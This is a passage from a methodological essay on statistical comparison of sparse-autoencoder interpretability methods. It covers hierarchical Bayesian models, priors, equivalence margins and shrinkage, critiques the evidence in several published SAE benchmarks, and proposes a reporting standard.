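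The family layer also separates predictions for a new task in a known family from predictions for a task in a new family. If we hold the overall mean fixed, A has an 82% probability of winning the next news task but only a 48% probability of winning a task from a new family. The 82% figure assumes that the noise is independent between news tasks. If those tasks share test examples, their agreement is weaker evidence.

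*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of model for AI evaluations. The model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, with layers for language models, for domains such as coding and reasoning, and for the benchmarks in each domain. In one example with two language models, ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical model found the same two differences, one on a coding benchmark and one on a reading benchmark. Both benchmarks had at least 1,000 questions, so there was little need to borrow information from the rest of the data.

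That example doesn't link the two models' answers to the same question, so it loses the benefit of pairing. For probes, modeling the paired differences directly is better. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* package is also designed for logs from Inspect, an evaluation framework, so you would need to convert a table of probe scores or write a custom model.

A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, tested hierarchical models against simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. This stability helps when data are expensive, but it does not show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when the prior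 is wrong.

The US standards agency NIST was more cautious in its study of similar regression models, which did not have to be Bayesian. It found that well-specified models gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and measured uncertainty more efficiently, but relied on more assumptions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) still uses a frequentist framework for its software, although one of the intervals it recommends counts in favour of Bayesian methods.

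### Priors when there are few groups

With 54 datasets, Corani and colleagues obtained the same posterior for the spread whether the prior's upper limit was 100 or 1,000 times the observed standard deviation. With very few groups, the posterior depends heavily on that limit. Suppose a paper compares probes on two language models and gives the spread between models a uniform prior. In a normal model with negligible noise, the posterior median of the spread is about 10 times the observed standard deviation with the lower limit and about 31 times with the higher.

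Six task families are better but still leave the between-family spread very uncertain. If we ignore noise, the family means in the constructed table and a uniform prior give a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.048 for that spread. With the mean over families fixed at −0.0033, the next family has a 66% chance of falling inside a ROPE of ±0.01 if the spread is 0.010, and a 17% chance if it is 0.048.

A common remedy is a half-normal prior, which makes very large spreads unlikely. For paired AUC differences, a scale of 0.02 would put 95% of the prior probability below 0.039. A scale that is too small shrinks the estimates too much. Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for the spread between domains, on the log-odds scale. Near 50% accuracy, 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points, but their two domains had accuracies of 47% and 84%. That example had thousands of questions,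 which was enough data to outweigh the prior, but a small study might not have enough.

The prior on the tail parameter ν can matter even with many tasks. In one comparison by Corani and colleagues, the probability in favour of the better classifier was 0.87 with their flexible prior and 0.95 with a fixed one. The artificial observation in the signed-rank test has a smaller effect, but moving it from one extreme to the other raised one probability from 0.944 to 0.961, crossing the usual threshold of 0.95.

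Luettgau and colleagues respond to the criticism that priors are subjective by arguing that an explicit prior lets other researchers criticise it. This is true only if papers publish their priors and show how the results change under different ones. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) similarly advises authors to specify the hierarchical model and justify its priors. For a small score table, a reasonable minimum check is to refit the model with the scale of each prior on a spread parameter halved and then doubled.

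### Exchangeable tasks

Shrinking the grammar result towards the overall mean assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the scores, the researcher has no reason to expect A's lead to be larger on one task than on another. Someone who already suspects that SAE features represent grammar poorly should not let news and code tasks pull the grammar estimate towards zero.

The usual reply is to add what is known about the tasks to the model. With a layer for task families, the model treats tasks as exchangeable only within their family, and a predictor such as the number of training examples can account for differences between tasks. This works when the relevant difference is known and several tasks share it. If there is only one grammar task, adding test examples or grammar datasets would help more than making the model more elaborate.

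Predictions for the next task depend on the same assumption, so they apply only to tasks of the kind already in the table.

### What a 95% rule guarantees

Declaring a winner whenever its posterior probability exceeds 95% can produce a false positive rate above 5%. With a flat prior on the mean and no ROPE, the rate is about 10% when the true mean is zero, because the error can favor either method. The rate is higher still for the Bayesian sign test with 12 tasks. Nine wins are enough to exceed 95%, and when two methods are evenly matched, one of them wins at least nine tasks 14.6% of the time.

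Benavoli and colleagues think two methods are practically never exactly equal, so they are not concerned about the error rate in that case. They justify the 95% rule by comparing the losses from a wrong decision and from no decision. If a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as making no decision, deciding is worthwhile when the chance of error is below 1/20. If it is only four times as bad, the 95% threshold falls to 75%. This is a better justification than convention, provided that someone has thought about the size of the losses.

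The probabilities are correct on average if the true differences follow the prior. Nobody can guarantee that, so a researcher who plans to use a fixed threshold should simulate tables with the same number of tasks and families, first with a true mean of zero and then with one at the edge of the ROPE. These are the cases readers worry about, so the researcher should report how often the threshold leads to a wrong decision in each.

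The equivalence rule from Luettgau and colleagues has a more basic problem. They calculate a separate interval for each language model and call the models equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model's accuracy has an interval of 0.80 to 0.90 and the other's has an interval of 0.86 to 0.88. Under this rule the models are equivalent, even though the first could be several points better or worse. Collecting less data on one model would widen its interval and make it easier to call the two equivalent. Comparing the posterior of the difference with a ROPE avoids this problem.

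### Shrinkage and multiple comparisons

Luettgau and colleagues state that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The argument is that shrinkage already makes extreme results less extreme. Benavoli and colleagues attribute this argument to the statistician Andrew Gelman and co-authors.

In the normal model, a 95% posterior interval excludes zero only if the shrunken estimate is more than 1.96 posterior standard deviations from zero. With w = 0.5 and a mean near zero, the observed difference must be at least 2.77 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. On a task where A and B are truly equal, the chance of a false claim falls from 5% to about 0.6%. If the methods barely differ on any task, the estimated spread will usually be small, w will be close to zero, and claims will be even rarer.

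Shrinkage therefore reduces false positives, much as a multiple-comparisons correction does, and the amount of shrinkage adapts to the data. But it doesn't hold the familywise error rate at a chosen level such as 5%, and it offers little protection when the true differences vary much more across tasks than the noise in each task's estimate. A paper that claims differences on individual tasks and needs a strict guarantee still needs Holm's procedure.

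The argument also applies only to comparisons within one hierarchical model. Benavoli and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of their ten pairs of classifiers, so the estimates for different pairs were not shrunk towards each other. They relied on the ROPE to reduce false claims and left a joint model for future work. Shrinkage also cannot account for layers, SAE widths or metrics that a researcher tried but left out of the analysis.

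## Checking published comparisons of interpretability methods

A reader can't add seeds to a finished paper or retune its baselines, but can check whether its claim goes further than its evidence. Six questions cover most of what matters:

| Question | Where to find the answer | What you can conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the target quantity? | The definition of the average or win rate, and the population it describes | One printed number is higher than another on the listed tasks |
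| What is the unit of replication? | Counts of trained SAEs, seeds and language models | The result covers these particular trained SAEs |
| How did the researchers tune the baselines? | Number of settings per method, and the data used to choose them | A as configured beat B as configured |
| How many tests did they run? | A list of layers, widths and metrics, or a dated plan | The result is a lead to follow up, because it may be the best of many |
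| How did they treat related tasks? | Family labels, or an error bar that resamples families | The true interval is probably wider than the printed one |
| What is the margin? | A smallest difference that matters, with a reason | The direction of a difference, but not its importance or equivalence |

Readers can sometimes check a comparison themselves when a paper leaves out the analysis. If the paper reports a score for each task, they can group related tasks into families and compute a confidence interval for the average difference between methods across families. If it reports only averages, they can calculate how much the difference would have to vary between tasks for the confidence interval to include zero.

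### SAEBench: over 200 SAEs, eight metrics

The *SAEBench* team trained over 200 SAEs, covering seven kinds at three widths and six target levels of sparsity, on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The paper mentions no repeat runs with new seeds, so a claim about one kind of SAE at one width on Gemma is based on about six SAEs. Only three of those had a target in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features.

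These three SAEs still provide some replication, because each comes from its own training run. If all seven designs were equally good and their errors independent, the same design would come first at all three sparsity levels only 1 time in 49. For this reason, the team recommends comparing designs across several sparsity levels. With only one run per level, though, a change in score between levels could come from either the sparsity or the training run.

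The main result is that Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested groups of features must each reconstruct the activations on their own, scored best on five of the eight metrics in the usual sparsity range. They did so despite reconstructing activations less accurately than two rival designs, which supports the team's argument that reconstruction accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how well an SAE will work for other uses. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better in general is weaker, because their lead on Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) did not appear on Pythia-160M. The team suggests that a small model represents the tested concepts poorly. This is plausible, but the evidence for the SCR lead still comes from only one layer of one model.

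The five metrics are also related. SCR and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) both use a collection of biographies and a collection of Amazon reviews, and the probing test takes its 35 tasks from five datasets, including these two. Chanin's audit advises against using SCR or TPP. Without them, Matryoshka SAEs lead on three of the remaining six metrics.

### A 14-point gain on eight datasets

An ordinary SAE feature responds to the inner product between its own direction and the activation, so it responds more strongly to longer activation vectors. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is a mistake, because most language models rescale activations before using them. Their SAE scores feature i as

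s_i = e^b × ‖x‖^a × cos(x, w_i) + offset

where ‖x‖ is the length of the activation x, measured from the decoder's offset, w_i is the feature's direction, and training sets a and b. With a = 1 this is the usual inner product, up to a constant, and with a = 0 the length has no effect. A version with one shared exponent settled at about 0.26. Another version gives each feature its own exponent.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, change a different part of the SAE. Their method, BeFOND, refines the features of each input over several steps, so that overlapping features compete to explain it. Both papers give the accuracy of a probe that uses only the single best feature:

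| | Naihin and Stambler | Vafaii and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 datasets | 113 tasks |
| Language model for the main result | Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 |
| SAE training seeds | 3 per design | 3 for BeFOND, 5 for each baseline |
| Aggregation | Equal weight per dataset | Equal weight per task |
| Baseline and new method | 0.667 and 0.813 | 0.774 and 0.789 |
| Standard deviation over seeds | 0.003 and 0.013 | 0.002 and 0.002 |

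(The BeFOND scores are for SAEs with about 524,000 features.)

Naihin and Stambler also report noise of ±0.0063 from refitting the probes with five seeds while keeping the SAE fixed. The standard deviation over training seeds measures variation from retraining the SAE, and implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.18 for the gain on these eight datasets. This gain is therefore much larger than the noise from training.

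Neither error term covers the choice of datasets, and the gain varies enormously between them. For one seed, the paper gives the accuracy on each dataset, here for the version with an exponent for each feature:

| Dataset | Standard | Cosine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural languages | 0.644 | 0.992 | +0.348 |
| Programming languages | 0.515 | 0.813 | +0.298 |
| Professions, set 1 | 0.669 | 0.862 | +0.193 |
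| Professions, set 2 | 0.559 | 0.758 | +0.199 |
| Professions, set 3 | 0.612 | 0.766 | +0.154 |
| Amazon product categories | 0.712 | 0.715 | +0.003 |
| Amazon sentiment | 0.915 | 0.880 | −0.035 |
| News topics | 0.705 | 0.735 | +0.030 |

The gains have a mean of 0.149 and a standard deviation of 0.139. Treating the datasets as independent gives a standard error of 0.049 and a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.27. But the three profession sets come from one collection of biographies, and two of the others use Amazon reviews. Averaging within sources leaves five values with a mean of 0.168 and an interval of −0.03 to 0.37. The 14-point gain is a fairly precise estimate for these eight datasets but a very imprecise one for new ones.

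The gain also depends on how long the SAEs train. In a separate experiment with the same dictionary size and sparsity but only 50 million training tokens, the standard SAE scored 0.731 and the cosine SAE 0.816, a gain of 8.5 points. With 500 million tokens, the cosine SAE scored about the same, but the standard one fell to 0.667. Much of the larger gain therefore comes from the standard SAE getting worse with more training. A mistake in the standard SAE is unlikely to explain its lower score, because an SAE that other researchers trained scored about 0.68. But a user could stop training the standard SAE earlier, so the gap between the best available versions of the two designs may be closer to 8 points than to 14.

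The gain also varied across language models. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 3.4 points, with a seed error of 0.3. On three sizes of Qwen3, it averaged 5.3, 11.7 and 9.2 points. On three models with a different kind of rescaling, the advantage did not hold in deep layers. The evidence supports a large improvement on Qwen3-8B and a positive but variable one on related models. Naihin and Stambler acknowledge these exceptions, but they recommend cosine scoring as the default for all models that rescale activations, which goes further than their results.

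### A smaller gain over 113 tasks

BeFOND's gain over the best baseline at the largest width is only 0.015, but results vary little across training seeds, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.011 to 0.019. This interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because every seed uses the same 113 tasks.

Readers can calculate how much the differences would have to vary between tasks for the result to be non-significant. With n independent tasks, a mean difference of 0.015 is significant if the standard deviation of the paired differences is below 0.015√n/t, where t is the usual critical value of about 2. That limit is 0.08 for 113 independent tasks. It falls to 0.04 if the tasks are equivalent to only 29 independent ones, as in one of the earlier groupings.

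It is hard to guess whether the real spread is below 0.04. Deshpande's comparison of two closely matched SAEs implied a spread of about 0.011 across families, but that comparison used five features and averaged over ten probe seeds. BeFOND differs from its baselines much more than those two SAEs differ from each other, and single-feature probes can give erratic results. In the cosine study, the spread was 0.139. A table with one row per task would show whether the spread is below 0.04.

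The choice of metric matters more at smaller widths. With about 16,000 features, the scores are:

| Method | Accuracy, 1 feature | AUC, 1 feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| BatchTopK | 0.767 | 0.798 | 0.729 |
| Matryoshka | 0.768 | 0.794 | 0.731 |
| Mean-field | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.696 |

(BatchTopK is a standard SAE design that keeps only the strongest features in each batch. Mean-field is another method that refines features step by step. RAVEL is the attribute-editing test from Chanin's audit.)

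BeFOND leads Matryoshka by 0.003 in accuracy, about one standard error over seeds, but trails BatchTopK by 0.017 in AUC, more than six standard errors. One possible reason is that BeFOND's features are nearly binary, so a single feature gives few distinct scores for ranking examples. The mean-field method uses the same cut-off as BeFOND, and its accuracy and AUC are equal to three decimals, as they would be for a binary feature on balanced classes. BatchTopK is still the better choice here for ranking examples.

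Vafaii and colleagues state that BeFOND outperforms every baseline on sparse probing, although they note that the AUC rankings vary with width. For single-feature accuracy, BeFOND outperforms every baseline only at the two largest widths. The best SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma models that the paper includes among its baselines, score slightly higher than BeFOND at about 16,000 features (0.7725 versus 0.771) and at about 65,000 (0.7788 versus 0.776). For AUC with five features, BatchTopK beats BeFOND at all four widths. The RAVEL results favor BeFOND much more strongly, and it leads every baseline by at least 0.037 at each width.

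The most striking claim about BeFOND is that it needs far less training data. At 524,000 features, it matched the accuracy of a released Gemma Scope SAE after about 6 million tokens, while the released SAE was trained on 8 billion, more than 1,000 times as many. But BatchTopK also reached an accuracy of 0.773 at that width with 50 million tokens, practically the same as Gemma Scope's 0.7735, so a large part of the saving is available without BeFOND. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK to process the same number of tokens, so its advantage would be much smaller if the methods were compared on total computation.

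### Why combining metrics requires weights

*SAEBench* does not combine its eight metrics into a single score because users have different priorities, the metrics differ in scale and noise, and any weights would be arbitrary. This is a good decision, because even two metrics can give several different rankings depending on how they are weighted.

Take the AUC and RAVEL scores of the first three methods in the last table, and suppose that someone wants one overall winner:

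| Way of combining AUC and RAVEL | BeFOND | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.784 | 0.764 | 0.763 |
| Rescaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with mean-field in the pool | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Rescaled in the same way, without mean-field | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average rank among the three | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

BeFOND wins under the first two rules, ties with BatchTopK under the third, and ties with both rivals under the fourth. Removing the mean-field method, which is last on both metrics, eliminates BeFOND's lead on the rescaled scores. The plain average treats 0.01 of AUC as equal to 0.01 of RAVEL, so it is less neutral than it looks. BeFOND beats BatchTopK only if RAVEL gets more than 23% of the weight.

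A single metric can also contain hidden weights. RAVEL averages a score for changing the intended attribute and a score for preserving the others. An edit that does nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. A RAVEL score of 0.6 is therefore only about 0.1 better than doing nothing, and readers should look at the two scores separately.

A constraint can replace weights when one goal is a requirement. *SAEBench* uses one in its unlearning metric, which measures how well an SAE can remove dangerous biology knowledge from a language model. The benchmark tries 16 combinations of settings, discards any with an accuracy below 0.99 on unrelated questions that the original model could answer, and records the lowest accuracy on the dangerous questions among the rest. This fits a user who can't accept side effects. However, each score is the best of up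 to 16 attempts, so it will look slightly better than the same settings would on new questions.

### How the choice of tasks changes the order

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) argues that the choice of benchmark tasks can change which machine-learning method appears to be best. The paper is about machine learning in general and predates SAE benchmarks. The work on rigging benchmarks described above came later and shows how someone could exploit this problem deliberately.

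The eight datasets in the cosine study show how much can depend on the choice. Suppose a suite had room for only four of them. There are 70 possible sets, and the cosine SAE beats the standard one on all 70, so the comparison between the two designs doesn't depend on any particular dataset in the suite. (The wide interval over sources is about datasets outside it.)

The order of the two cosine versions is much less stable. The version with an exponent for each feature has the higher mean over all eight datasets, but the version with a shared exponent scores higher on 14 of the 70 sets. Most of the difference comes from the programming-language dataset. Over three training seeds, the means are 0.813 and 0.808, a difference smaller than the standard error of about 0.008. Naihin and Stambler recommend the first version partly because it has the best probing score, but these results don't establish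 that it does.

### Comparisons with simple methods

Beating a weak baseline is little evidence that a method is good. In *SAEBench*, every SAE beat a probe on the same number of raw activation dimensions, which had an accuracy of 0.65 on Gemma. But as with max-pooling earlier, single raw dimensions are an easy baseline to beat.

Two other benchmarks from 2025 include stronger alternatives. AxBench, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tests methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model's output towards them. Naihin and Stambler note that prompting steered models better than SAEs did on this benchmark. This result matters to someone who wants to control a model and could write a prompt instead. It is weaker evidence about whether SAE features correspond to real concepts, because a feature could correspond to a real concept and still steer the model poorly.

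The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, separately tests how well methods find the parts of a model that carry out a task and how well they find where the model stores a particular variable. On the second test, SAE features did no better than raw neurons, and a supervised method did best. Separate scores avoid the problem of how to weight the two tests, but readers should check whether a claim about "interpretability methods" rests on only one of them.

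### Tests against random baselines

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses baselines that should do badly if the metrics measure what SAEs have learned. It introduces three kinds of SAE with either the feature directions or the activation patterns restricted to random values. Their scores came close to those of fully trained SAEs:

| Metric | Random baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
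| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The paper's conclusion that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is a claim of equivalence, so it needs a margin and an interval. Two of the gaps are 0.03, which exceeds the common margin of 0.01. Chanin's minimum reliable difference for single-feature probing was 0.035 on the 5-dataset suite and 0.004 on the 113-dataset suite, so a gap of 0.03 could be noise on the first suite and a reliable difference on the second.

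The paper's broader conclusion, that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, doesn't require trained SAEs and random baselines to be equivalent. If the probing scores are accuracies on balanced tasks, guessing gives 0.50. Trained SAEs improve on that by 0.22 and the random baselines by 0.19, so about 86% of the improvement is possible with random features or activation patterns. One likely reason is that the probe uses labels to pick the best of thousands of features, and some will fit by chance. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence of learning, though this doesn't mean trained SAEs have learned nothing.

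*SAEBench* reports a related check that randomises the language model instead of the SAE. It compares SAEs trained on the normal Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy with random starting weights. The SAEs from the normal model did much better on probing and SCR, only slightly better on automated interpretability, and worse on TPP. The paper warns against reading much into the TPP result, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. That warning is reasonable, but it also means TPP scores are hard to compare across language models.

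### Replacing proxies with known features

Real language models come without a list of their true features, so benchmarks have to rely on indirect measures. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features:

1. Decide which features are active. A few are common and most are rare, with some correlation between them.
2. Switch off any specific feature whose general parent is inactive, as "golden retriever" would be without "dog".
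3. Give each active feature a strength, and add up their directions to make a vector of 768 numbers.

The SAE receives only the vectors. Researchers can then check whether its features point in the true directions and fire at the right times. Training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a high-end GPU, so it was practical to use five seeds for every setting. For most designs, the variation between seeds is too small to see in the plots.

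Several results agree with those from real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs again identified features best despite poor reconstruction. The benchmark also exposed a problem with matching pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time, that would be hard to detect elsewhere. They reconstructed the vectors best but recovered the true features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved their reconstruction but worsened their recovery of features.

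A comparison needs checking even when the true features are known. The earlier comparison between logistic regression (F1 of 0.974) and the best SAE (about 0.88) treated the two methods differently. The researchers tuned a separate threshold for each logistic regression probe to maximise F1, but counted an SAE feature as firing whenever its activation was above zero. The probe average also covers the 4,096 most common features, while the SAE average covers whichever true feature each SAE feature matches best. A fair comparison would tune thresholds for both methods and test them on the same features. Logistic regression may well still score higher, but it's uncertain by how much.

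The choice of metric also matters. In the synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. These recovery rates can't be compared directly with an F1 of 0.88, because F1 averages over the features the SAE has and doesn't penalise it for the true features it misses. In the standard setup of *SynthSAEBench*, the SAE has 4,096 features, too few to give each of the 16,384 true features its own.

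The main limitation is that nobody knows how closely the artificial data resemble a real model. Every feature is a straight direction by construction, and the researchers had to guess the number of features, how they correlate and how much they overlap. They varied several of these choices, and the leading designs usually stayed the same. But when they made feature strengths vary greatly, the oldest SAE design recovered the true directions best. The five seeds measure the noise from training on one artificial setup, but not the uncertainty about whether that setup resembles a real model.

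BeFOND's results partly test whether findings on synthetic data carry over to real models. In a version of the synthetic benchmark with as many SAE features as true ones, BeFOND beat every baseline that Vafaii and colleagues tested, including on rare features. On Gemma, it led on RAVEL but not on five-feature AUC. Synthetic data seem useful for eliminating weak designs and learning why they fail, but the final comparison still has to use real models. *SynthSAEBench* recommends the same approach.

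### A short reporting standard

Most of the checks in this section needed numbers that researchers already have when they write a paper. Five items would let readers do the rest:

- **The per-task table.** Give one row for each task, method and SAE training seed, with the validation score, the test score and the number of test examples in each class. Two methods on 113 tasks with three seeds need only 678 rows.
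- **Family labels.** Assign every task to a family before seeing the scores, and add a coarser grouping where the choice is debatable.
- **Seeds.** List the seeds for the SAE, the probe and the data split separately, along with any rule for choosing among runs.
- **The margin.** State the smallest difference that would matter, the reason for it and the date of the decision.
- **The list of tests.** Include every layer, width, metric and dataset that the researchers tried, including those they dropped.

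The paper's summary can then be brief. For the constructed table, with a margin of 0.01 and assuming one SAE and one language model, it could read: "Averaged over six task families, A scored 0.0033 lower than B in AUC (95% interval −0.019 to +0.012). The data establish neither a difference nor equivalence. A's largest loss was 0.030, on grammar. We ran one planned test and did not retrain the SAE."
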